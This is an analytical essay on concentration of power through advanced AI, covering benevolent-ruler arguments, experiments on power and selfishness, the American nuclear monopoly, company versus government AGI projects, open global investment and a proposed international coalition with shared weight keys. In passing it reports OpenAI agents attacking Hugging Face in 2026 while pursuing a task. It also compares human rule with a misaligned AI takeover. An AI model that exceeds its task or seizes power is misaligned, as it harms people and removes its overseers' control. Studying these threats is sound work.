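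Hadshar considers these arguments plausible but not particularly compelling. The argument from cost is the best of them, because it doesn't require a saint.

### Spite, ideology and indifference

The argument from cost works for any ruler who cares about strangers at all, but a ruler who hated a religion or an ethnic group could also persecute millions of people for a tiny fraction of world output. That ruler would no longer have to worry about revenge or foreign armies.

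Some regimes have persecuted people even when it harmed their own interests. In the spring and summer of 1944, while Germany was losing the war, the Nazi government used trains and guards to deport more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of whom it murdered at Auschwitz. Fear of losing power can't explain this, and a more secure hold on power would not have prevented it.

A ruler might also not care about other people. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant objected that people never turn to helping others once their own needs are met. Most people in rich countries have far more than they need to survive, yet they keep wanting more and share little with strangers. The same participant thought a dictator might find AI companions more attractive than human ones and have no use for other people. Another replied that most human desires beyond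 the physical ones involve other people, so even a selfish ruler would want them around. This is some reason to expect that other people would survive, but much less reason to expect that the ruler would treat them well, since people also want others to fear them.

### What kind of person takes power

Davidson expects rulers who seize power to be more likely than most people to have "dark triad" traits: narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others, and a lack of empathy. They may therefore care less about strangers than a person chosen at random, who would probably care at least a little.

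Differences in people's willingness to seize power can greatly affect who ends up holding it. Suppose 5% of the people with an opportunity to seize power are ruthless, and half of them would take it, compared with 2% of the others. About 57% of those who seized power would then be ruthless.

The reluctant leader changes this calculation. If there were a real emergency and 20% of the others were willing to act, only about 12% of those who took power would be ruthless. So a leader who took control in response to a danger is much more reassuring if outsiders could also see it than if only the leader did, because ambitious people also have good reason to announce an emergency.

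A company could also become the single leader by doing the best research, without seizing power. Its chief executive would have been selected differently from someone who staged a coup. But competition selects for ambition and perhaps for a taste for risk, neither of which is the same as concern for other people.

Power may change the person who has it. Hadshar argues that even a well-meaning ruler would be tempted to abandon other people's interests whenever they became inconvenient, because the ruler would face no consequences. A leader's good intentions today are therefore weak evidence of how they would act later.

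### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Good intentions would not be enough if a ruler were badly mistaken. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward to make China rich within a few years. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain based on those figures, leaving many villages with too little to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against other critics. The famine continued into 1961 and killed tens of millions of people.

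AI would probably give a ruler better information than frightened officials gave Mao during the Great Leap Forward. It could measure the harvest by satellite, and fear of punishment would not distort its reports. But the ruler would still have to ask the question and accept the answer, and could have the AI retrained if its advice was unwelcome. Mao also still had colleagues powerful enough to help end the policy, whereas a ruler with a fully automated state might have none.

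Moral mistakes, such as the Romans' acceptance of slavery, are harder to notice than a failed harvest because they don't show up in any statistic. Hadshar notes that even a reflective ruler would draw on a narrow range of experience and might miss what a wider discussion would turn up.

### Experiments that give people power over others' pay

Psychologists have tried to find out whether power itself makes people more selfish. Surveys of real leaders can't settle this, because selfish people may be more likely to seek power. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing leaders at random.

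*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with business students in Switzerland. In the first, 162 of the 478 participants served as leaders, and each chose once how to divide real money. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. In a generous option, the leader gave up 10 points and each follower gained 20. In a selfish option, the leader gained 50 points and the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180.

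The researchers varied leaders' power by giving them either one follower or three, and either three options or four. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) later repeated this game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how often leaders chose a selfish or very selfish option. The figures for the first study are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the second come from a count of the choices.

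| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Both studies found that leaders with more options took more for themselves. Only the first found the same for leaders with more followers, so the second replicated it only in part. Even the effect of extra options disappeared when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. They suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are.

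It is also debatable how much of this is due to power. The fourth option offered three times the extra profit of the third, so it increased temptation as well as freedom of choice. When a leader with three followers chose the selfish option, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have made the choice easier to justify.

The second Swiss experiment reveals more about broken promises. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% picked the selfish option. Bendahan and colleagues then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each, and gave 72 of them more power partway through. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with little power never chose that option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better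 at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in people with high testosterone.

Here too, extra options mattered more than extra followers. Selfish choices rose only slightly when leaders got more followers (p = 0.06), then rose sharply when they got the very selfish option.

In a related experiment, Hoeft and Mill studied a game in which people contribute to a common fund and one player can punish the others. They found a high level of abuse, meaning use of this power for personal gain, in every version.

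Research on the effects of merely feeling powerful is much less consistent. Participants typically recall a time when they had power over someone, and researchers then observe their behaviour. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect on helpful behaviour. According to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a large project called Many Labs 3 also failed to replicate a well-known finding that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view.

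One possible reason is that the method often doesn't work. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the usual techniques did not make people feel significantly more powerful. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues defend the method but found that its effects, including the one on unethical behaviour, shrink or reverse when people struggle to think of a memory. These failures have little bearing on the payment games, because leaders in those games actually controlled other people's money.

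The games suggest that some people who would otherwise behave decently take more when they get a more profitable opportunity. They can't show what absolute power does, because the students divide only a few dollars in an hour-long laboratory session and are still subject to laws and police.

The games also don't contradict the argument that kindness would cost an immensely rich ruler almost nothing, because the selfish choice in them was profitable. The generous option tests that argument more closely. It took 10 points from the leader and gave 20 to a single follower, or 60 in total to three followers. In the study by Giurge and colleagues, 34% of leaders chose it when they had one follower and 44% when they had three. The difference is in the direction optimists would predict, but it is too small to rule out chance, and most leaders declined the option even with three followers.

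### The economic records of autocrats

The records of national leaders provide evidence about how people use great power. Supporters of strong leaders often cite Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore while it became rich, as proof that a capable autocrat can do more for a country than a divided parliament.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines how individual leaders affect economic growth, using 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. The paper finds large effects in autocracies and no detectable effect in democracies. An autocrat can therefore make a country's growth much better or much worse.

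In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to compare how often autocrats help and harm economic growth. In a sample that large, some autocrats will preside over fast growth by luck, just as some people will get eight heads in ten coin tosses. Rizio and Skali found no more successful autocrats than luck would produce, but significantly more harmful ones. Even the successful autocrats seemed mostly to have inherited their success, because growth was about as fast before they took power.

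Official figures may also overstate growth under autocrats. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with satellite images of lights at night and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. Easterly and Pennings (2020) argue in *Leader Value Added* that average growth under a leader is a poor guide to what that leader contributed, because growth is so erratic. This makes it harder to identify both good and bad autocrats from their growth records.

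These studies are good evidence that unchecked rulers don't usually govern better, but weaker evidence about a ruler with superintelligence. Many autocrats ruin economies through incompetence or by rewarding the supporters who keep them in power, and a ruler with AI might not be incompetent or need those supporters. National income also leaves out most of what people fear from a tyrant, since a government can increase output while torturing its critics.

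### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This is the closest modern case to a single leader with a new and terrifying technology.

The United States used the atomic bomb almost as soon as it had built one. In August 1945 it destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians. After Japan surrendered, the United States never used another in war. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. In 1946 Congress put the nuclear programme under a civilian commission and banned sharing its secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

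Some officials wanted to protect the monopoly by force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would let no country build atomic weapons unless it was a firm and trusted ally, and would destroy any other country's facilities before it became a threat. The idea became more public after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address, calling it a weapon of dictators.

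The government also offered to give up the monopoly. In early 1946, a group of advisers under David Lilienthal drew up a plan at the request of a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the process, from uranium mines to the plants that produced bomb material. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's reactor was peaceful, because any country running such a plant by itself would be breaking the rules.

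Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch added tougher terms. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to avoid it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then agree on controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

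Each side had good reason to distrust the other's timetable. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check whether anyone else was building some. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he might have refused any version. The United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll during the negotiations, which probably made agreement harder.

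The atomic monopoly gave the Americans much less power than they might have expected. In 1948 the Soviet Union supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and then blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Americans broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

This weakness had several causes. The United States had only 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year after that, and teams of specialists needed two days to assemble each one. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet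 Union surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance. The monopoly also ended sooner than the CIA had expected, as it had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

American restraint in these years is encouraging, because a more aggressive government might have attacked. But it is hard to know how much of that restraint came from decency. NSC-68, a government policy review from April 1950, argued that most Americans would find a preventive war unacceptable, and also that it would probably fail. A leader with superintelligence might expect such an attack to succeed. Elections, Congress and a free press also checked Truman's power.

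The case complicates the argument for having a single AI leader to stop proliferation. The United States was either too decent or too weak to stop its main rival, and the technology spread. A leader willing to disarm every rival by force would have prevented that, but such a leader might show less restraint in other matters.

### A human dictator compared with an AI takeover

A misaligned AI could also end up with unchecked power, so it matters whether a human ruler would be better or worse. Davidson leans towards thinking a human would be worse, though he presents this as a rough note and has limited confidence in it.

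Davidson reasons that evolution favored selfishness and cruelty in people when these were advantageous, whereas developers reward AI models for being honest and helpful, and can watch them much more closely than a society can watch a person. The people most likely to seize power are worse than average, and people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange aims would have little reason to do. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid enormous blunders, for example in exchanges of threats, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

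He recognizes serious problems with the argument. An AI that seized power would, by definition, be one that had not learned to accept human control, and its other training might have failed as well. Most people, despite their differences, enjoy friendship, games and love, but nobody knows how widely the values of future AIs might vary. Future models may also learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward efficiency more than kindness. An AI trained that way might fill the future with activity that is worthless to humans.

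The main objection in the discussion of his note is that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to cause extinction. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other aim. People might eventually free themselves from a terrible dictator, but they could not recover from extinction. Another participant replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, so history is a poor guide to how a dictator who could replace everyone with machines would act.

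The objection about extinction seems stronger than the reply, because the reply depends on a ruler being exceptionally malicious or indifferent. Later events have also weakened the case for Davidson's confidence in the good character of AI. In early 2025, he was extrapolating mainly from how models behaved in conversation. The training that makes a model pleasant to talk to did not stop OpenAI agents from attacking Hugging Face in 2026 while pursuing a task. Still, someone who thinks deliberate, lasting torture is much worse than extinction could reasonably fear a human ruler more than an AI.

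### A tolerable future and a very good one

Even if the argument from cost is right, it shows only that people would live well. A ruler could spend 1% of the world's resources on everyone else and use the rest to build monuments to himself on other planets. Everyone would be healthy, rich and safe, but nobody else would have any say in what happens next.

Someone who judges the future by how well each existing person lives would call this close to ideal. Another 10% of the world's resources might make people slightly happier, but they already have nearly everything they need.

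A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible in the universe, would consider this world a disaster. If twice the resources could support twice as many happy lives, the monuments would displace 99% of the happy lives that could have existed. A total utilitarian would then rank the kind ruler's world much closer to extinction than to the best possible future, with a score of 1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 100.

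Other views fall in between. Besides the loss of political equality, Hadshar mentions the loss of diversity, since a few people's tastes would decide which ways of life survived. Some think that variety is valuable in itself. Someone unsure which of these views is correct has a further reason for concern, because a permanent ruler who chose the wrong one would impose it on everybody. That person might accept a kind ruler for twenty years but not permanently.

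## Choosing between a company and a national government as leader

All the leading AI developers are companies. Governments fund and regulate them, but none was openly running a comparable project when *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compared ways to organize one. A company is therefore the most likely leader by default. To lead instead, a national government would have to build its own project or take over a company's.

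### Who decides, and who can remove them

Companies and democracies both have formal ways to check and remove their leaders. In a company, shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the chief executive. In a democracy, voters elect the government, the legislature controls its budget, and courts can overrule it.

Forethought argues that democratic government is the better choice if the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. Corporate governance exists to run businesses, and nobody has tested it on political power. If a company's AGI obeyed the chief executive, the likely result would be autocracy. If it obeyed the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, make a deal with the largest shareholders, or ignore them all once the AGI was running. Even if the company's rules held, its largest shareholders, probably a small part of society, would have power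 over everyone else. Democratic government has a much better record of controlling political power, and more people accept its right to rule.

Two recent cases support these doubts about boards. In both, the board had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not make the decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In November 2026, the board of the chip designer Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. The White House allegedly lobbied hard for his return, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

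Elections are better tested, but they are slow. An American president serves four-year terms, Congress has never removed one by impeachment, and an intelligence explosion might take only months. Democratic checks also depend on citizens who want them. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought it would be good to have a strong leader or the armed forces in charge. In the countries most likely to join an international AGI project, 31% thought so. The survey had no questions about AI, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer a company or a government to lead. But it is a reason not to assume that voters would always resist a leader who used AGI to escape the usual limits.

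Forethought also expects the state to step in once a company becomes extremely powerful. The real choice would then be between a government project planned in advance and one put together in a hurry. This is plausible, but a government can step in without taking over. Bostrom points out that private companies make most advanced American weapons, yet the government controls much of what they do. It is their main customer, vets their staff, places its own employees in their factories, and can force them to fill its orders first. It could probably get access to a company's best AI in similar ways.

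### What happens if the leader turns bad

If the head of an AI company tried to seize power, the government could arrest the executives, cut off the electricity or occupy the data centres. If a head of government tried to do so with a national AGI project, nobody else in the country would have comparable force. Forethought favours a government-led project on other grounds, but it accepts that such a project lacks this check and doesn't claim that it would be better overall.

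Bostrom describes the difference in terms of vetoes. A company can decide not to build or release a dangerous system, and if it goes ahead, the government can still forbid it. In a national project, only the government has a veto. For example, if the company stopped 60% of dangerous plans and the government stopped 60% of the rest, 16% would get past both, compared with 40% if only the government had a veto.

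Requiring both a company and a government to approve an AI system helps less if they make the same mistakes. If both fear losing to China, they might approve the same risky system. The company's veto is also weak against a determined government, which could use emergency powers to demand its cooperation.

The government's veto may weaken in a fast takeoff, because writing and passing new rules takes time. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement. The faster AI develops, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. He suggests officials could meet the company's leaders regularly or work inside the company. This would let them learn of problems sooner, but they might become too close to the company to oppose it.

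Which leader is safer therefore depends partly on how powerful the AI becomes. As long as the government can still shut the company down, a company is probably safer, because both the company and the government would have to fail. If the company's AI became strong enough to defy the government, that advantage would disappear, and everyone would depend on the company's board. Forethought's case for a government project is strongest in that situation. But a government might not know whether the AI had become that strong until it was too late to act.

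### How well each keeps secrets

Governments can hide large projects from the people who are supposed to oversee them. During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Bostrom notes that even they received very little information. In 1943, Harry Truman asked about one of the project's sites while leading a Senate investigation into military spending, but he dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. He later became vice president but did not learn what the project was for until after President Roosevelt died in April 1945.

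The Manhattan Project was better at keeping its secrets from Congress than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Stalin therefore knew more about the project than almost anyone in Congress did. An AGI project with the same kind of secrecy could fail to prevent proliferation and still leave its leaders with little oversight.

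An AGI project might be even easier to hide from legislators than the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. A project that had automated its research might need very few.

Companies have more trouble than governments keeping secrets from competitors, because employees change jobs and take ideas with them. A company also can't legally classify its work to hide it from the courts. If it sells shares to the public, it has to disclose its finances and main risks, and the law gives some protection to employees who report wrongdoing. Bostrom lists these requirements among the reasons AI companies might avoid the stock market, since disclosures could reveal valuable information to rivals.

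A government could reduce the risk of spying by vetting a company's technical staff and setting security standards, without making the whole project secret. For someone worried about both theft and unchecked power, this looks better than a classified national project. But it works only if someone outside the company and the president's circle can still find out what the AI is doing.

### Open global investment

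Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares in them, and the state regulates them. This is close to the present system, and he offers it as an option for the period before full superintelligence rather than as a permanent way to govern the world. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

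In his example of a single American company, anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Other classes of share could carry 10 or 1,000 votes. The company might sell these only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, or give the shares with the most votes to its founders and other key parties. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The United States could still ban unsafe products or stop the company from developing more advanced models.

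Bostrom hopes that shared ownership would make conflict less likely. A foreign government with shares would profit if the American company succeeded and would have some say in its decisions, so it would have less reason to sabotage the company or rush to beat it. He admits that shares alone would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

Investors would also need to believe that the United States would not seize the company once it became extremely valuable. The government could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalize it or impose punitive taxes. The company could put data centres in several countries, which would then have something to seize if the United States broke its word. Bostrom suggests a technical lock that would shut down the company's data centres if enough countries withdrew their approval.

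He argues that American property rights are a fairly strong safeguard, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. But these rights protect investors' money better than their control, since the government could still take over the AGI by buying every share at a fair price.

### What the Gini comparison measures

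Bostrom also defends open investment as fairer than a national project. An American government project would exclude everyone outside the United States, about 95.8% of the world's population. To compare the two, he uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is based on the Lorenz curve, which shows what fraction of total wealth the poorest 10% of the world's people own together, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. When everyone owns the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal line, B is 0.5, and the coefficient is 0.

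Suppose every American has an equal stake in a national project and nobody else has any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B = 0.958, or about 0.96.

The Gini coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Standard databases don't give one for world share ownership, but shares are more concentrated than other wealth, so Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. He concludes that ownership of an open company would be less unequal than ownership of an American national project. Taxes on the company's profits could spread the benefits further.

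The advantage is small, and it depends on who owns the company. The estimate covers shares in general, but founders, employees and early investors own a large part of some AI companies. If a few such insiders owned a fraction x of the company, and the other shares followed the world pattern with a coefficient of 0.91, the overall coefficient would be x + 0.91(1 − x). This would equal the national project's coefficient if the insiders owned about 53%.

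The measure also favours countries with large populations. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a Chinese national project with equal stakes for every citizen would have a coefficient of 0.83, much lower than the figure for open investment. But such a project probably would not spread control more widely, because Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out of office.

Applying the measure to votes instead of profits doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a company has 999 million ordinary shares with one vote each and one million special shares with 1,000 votes each. Ten founders own all the special shares. They receive 0.1% of the profits but have just over 50% of the votes, so they can elect the whole board. If the other shares follow the world pattern, the Gini coefficient for votes is about 0.955. A national project in which every American had an equal vote would score almost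 the same, 0.958, even though tens of millions of people would have to agree to control the project and only ten control the company.

The comparison is therefore useful for judging who gets the money, but not who has power. A better test of control is the smallest number of people who could get their way against everyone else. For the company in the example, that number is at most ten. For a national project, it could be tens of millions of voters if elections and courts worked, but only one person if the president could ignore them.

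Even without special shares, voting power in large companies is more concentrated than ownership. Three investment firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also decide on behalf of many people. The comparison is reasonable, but every citizen has a vote in an election, while people with no savings have no influence over an investment firm. Bostrom replies that the world's poor might have even less influence over a national project in a foreign country, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

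### Objections to open global investment

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant said they had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because they did not want to endorse another AI company. This critic thought the founders and early investors of AI companies had made a catastrophe more likely, and objected to a system that would reward them with enormous wealth or influence. Bostrom answered that governments should be reluctant to punish people afterwards for following the existing rules. They could still raise taxes on the very largest fortunes, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. Such taxes would reduce the founders' wealth without removing their power over the company.

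Another critic feared that the insiders who built a superintelligence might make it favour them over the public and even over other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of universities and charities misuse their positions too, so critics would need to show that companies are worse. He thought whether they are might depend on who was likely to run each kind of project. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers a government project, but it also means that good ownership rules can't make up for a bad leader who controls the AI directly.

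A third participant thought the proposal did little more than let companies do as they like, and asked how it would stop one from trying to take over the world. Bostrom said the host government could watch companies closely and put safeguards in place, and that someone in a government laboratory could also attempt a takeover. His model therefore depends heavily on the host government being strong enough and willing to restrain the company.

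### The American government and AI companies in 2026

The United States has no broad federal law on AI, and its government relies mostly on voluntary promises. President Trump signed an executive order around the start of June asking companies to let the government test new models up to 30 days before release, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Blindsides CEO Buddies With Plan for Wild Power Grab*. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI.

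Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight in the agreement. Each company will monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The agreement does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or require one method of testing. It could make a company more likely to stop a dangerous project of its own, but it gives the government no new power to do so.

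On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, and it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the group answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

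The force's main purpose is to keep the United States ahead. Clayton has rejected calls for a pause and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The government's veto offers less protection if the official coordinating its AI policy sees delay as the greater danger. The arrangement also gives the president a central role, so it would do little to restrain a president who wanted to use a company's AI to gain power.

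US politicians have also discussed partial public ownership of the companies. In June, Trump said he was considering government stakes in large AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% public stake in them, although no legal mechanism existed for this, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares.

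On 1 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump had since ruled out nationalizing the leading AI developers but said he "might" take stakes in them. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in the company. In late November, Trump said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia. He had not raised it with the company, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed the idea, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The government set a precedent in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

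These proposals would have different effects on control. At OpenAI's June value of $850 billion, a 5% stake was worth about $42 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. A stake that size would bring the government money but would not let it outvote the other owners. Sanders's plan would give the government half the shares and seats on the companies' boards, so it could probably control the companies. The company's veto and the government's would then no longer be independent. Even a small stake could create a conflict of interest, because the government would lose money if it stopped a profitable but dangerous product.

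### The state and AI companies in China

One participant in the discussion of open investment doubted that the model could work in China, where property rights are weaker and the Communist Party interferes more in business. Bostrom agreed that these conditions make it less likely there, but thought it would still be better than the closest alternatives if investors could get reliable protection.

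The Chinese state has shown that it can control private technology companies without owning much of them. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. In April 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the technology company behind TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

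These cases are several years old and neither was about advanced AI, but they suggest how the government would treat a company far ahead in AI. Its executives would have little chance of refusing an order from the party's leaders, and neither courts nor voters could protect them. A Chinese company with a decisive lead would probably give the party's leaders much the same power as a state project would, so the choice between a company and a national government matters much less in China than in the United States.

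## Giving the lead to a coalition of countries

Several governments could build AGI together and promise not to build it separately. That would limit proliferation by keeping the number of developers close to one, and no single president, party or board would control the AGI. If one member tried to take over, the others would have a reason to object and, with the right rules, the means to stop it.

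Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops this idea in detail and includes a draft treaty, though Forethought presents it as work in progress. The plan mainly aims to give the project a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time and to prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. With a monopoly, the project could pause for a few months at dangerous moments, ban the most dangerous uses of AI, and guard one set of model weights instead of several.

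### What Intelsat was

The plan's nickname is "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it brought in partners largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Congress passed the necessary law in 1962, and in 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

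Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

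In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the final agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of votes at 40% and began moving management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

The United States could accept this partly because the most important early choices, such as the type of satellite, had already been made, and partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to give up control.

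### The proposed AGI project

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence in the "Five Eyes" partnership. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is also important to that industry, but it would not be a founder because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join. China and Taiwan could both become ordinary members, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei".

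Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own. Anyone who wanted to use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project would pay one or more existing companies to develop its AI, and might fund training runs three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks greater control over its development outweighs that drawback.

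The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the last 23%, but only countries would get votes. Countries in good standing that did not join would still receive profits, access to some models and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

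Two physical safeguards would protect the other founders from the United States. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to off-switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed.

One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a certain kind of curve. The project could hide the secret key in such a curve and give each founder one point on it. Any six founders could then work out the key, but five would learn nothing about it, because countless curves would still fit their points.

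### Working through a vote

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and nobody could outvote it. Forethought wants this, because the project would move faster and be easier to sell to American politicians. Its partners would have a say only in major decisions, which include:

- which company develops the AI;
- limits on what the AI may be trained to do, such as a ban on loyalty to one person or country;
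- when to deploy a model or release its weights;
- which countries are in good standing;
- changes to the treaty.

The list omits use of a model inside the project. This is a serious gap, because an intelligence explosion would happen there, before anyone deployed anything. The treaty does require a two-thirds vote on a general safety policy for development, so the partners could use that policy to limit automated research. If they forgot to, the United States could probably start such research without asking them.

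To release a model's weights under the draft treaty, the United States would need two-thirds of the votes. How many other countries would have to vote with it depends on who has votes. Companies would have none, and the draft does not settle whether the shares reserved for countries in good standing would carry any. If the other eight founders each had an equal share of just under 1.9%, the number of countries needed would be as follows.

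| Shares with votes | Votes, as % of all shares | US part of the votes | Founding partners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders and reserved shares | 77 | 68% | None |
| Founders and purchased shares, all owned by countries | 90 | 58% | Five |
| All shares, with countries owning all purchased ones | 100 | 52% | Eight |

In the first two cases, the United States could by itself release the weights, decide which countries were in good standing, and rewrite the treaty. It would have these powers whenever no more than 78% of the shares carried votes, which is quite likely in the project's early years because the project would sell the last 23% in stages.

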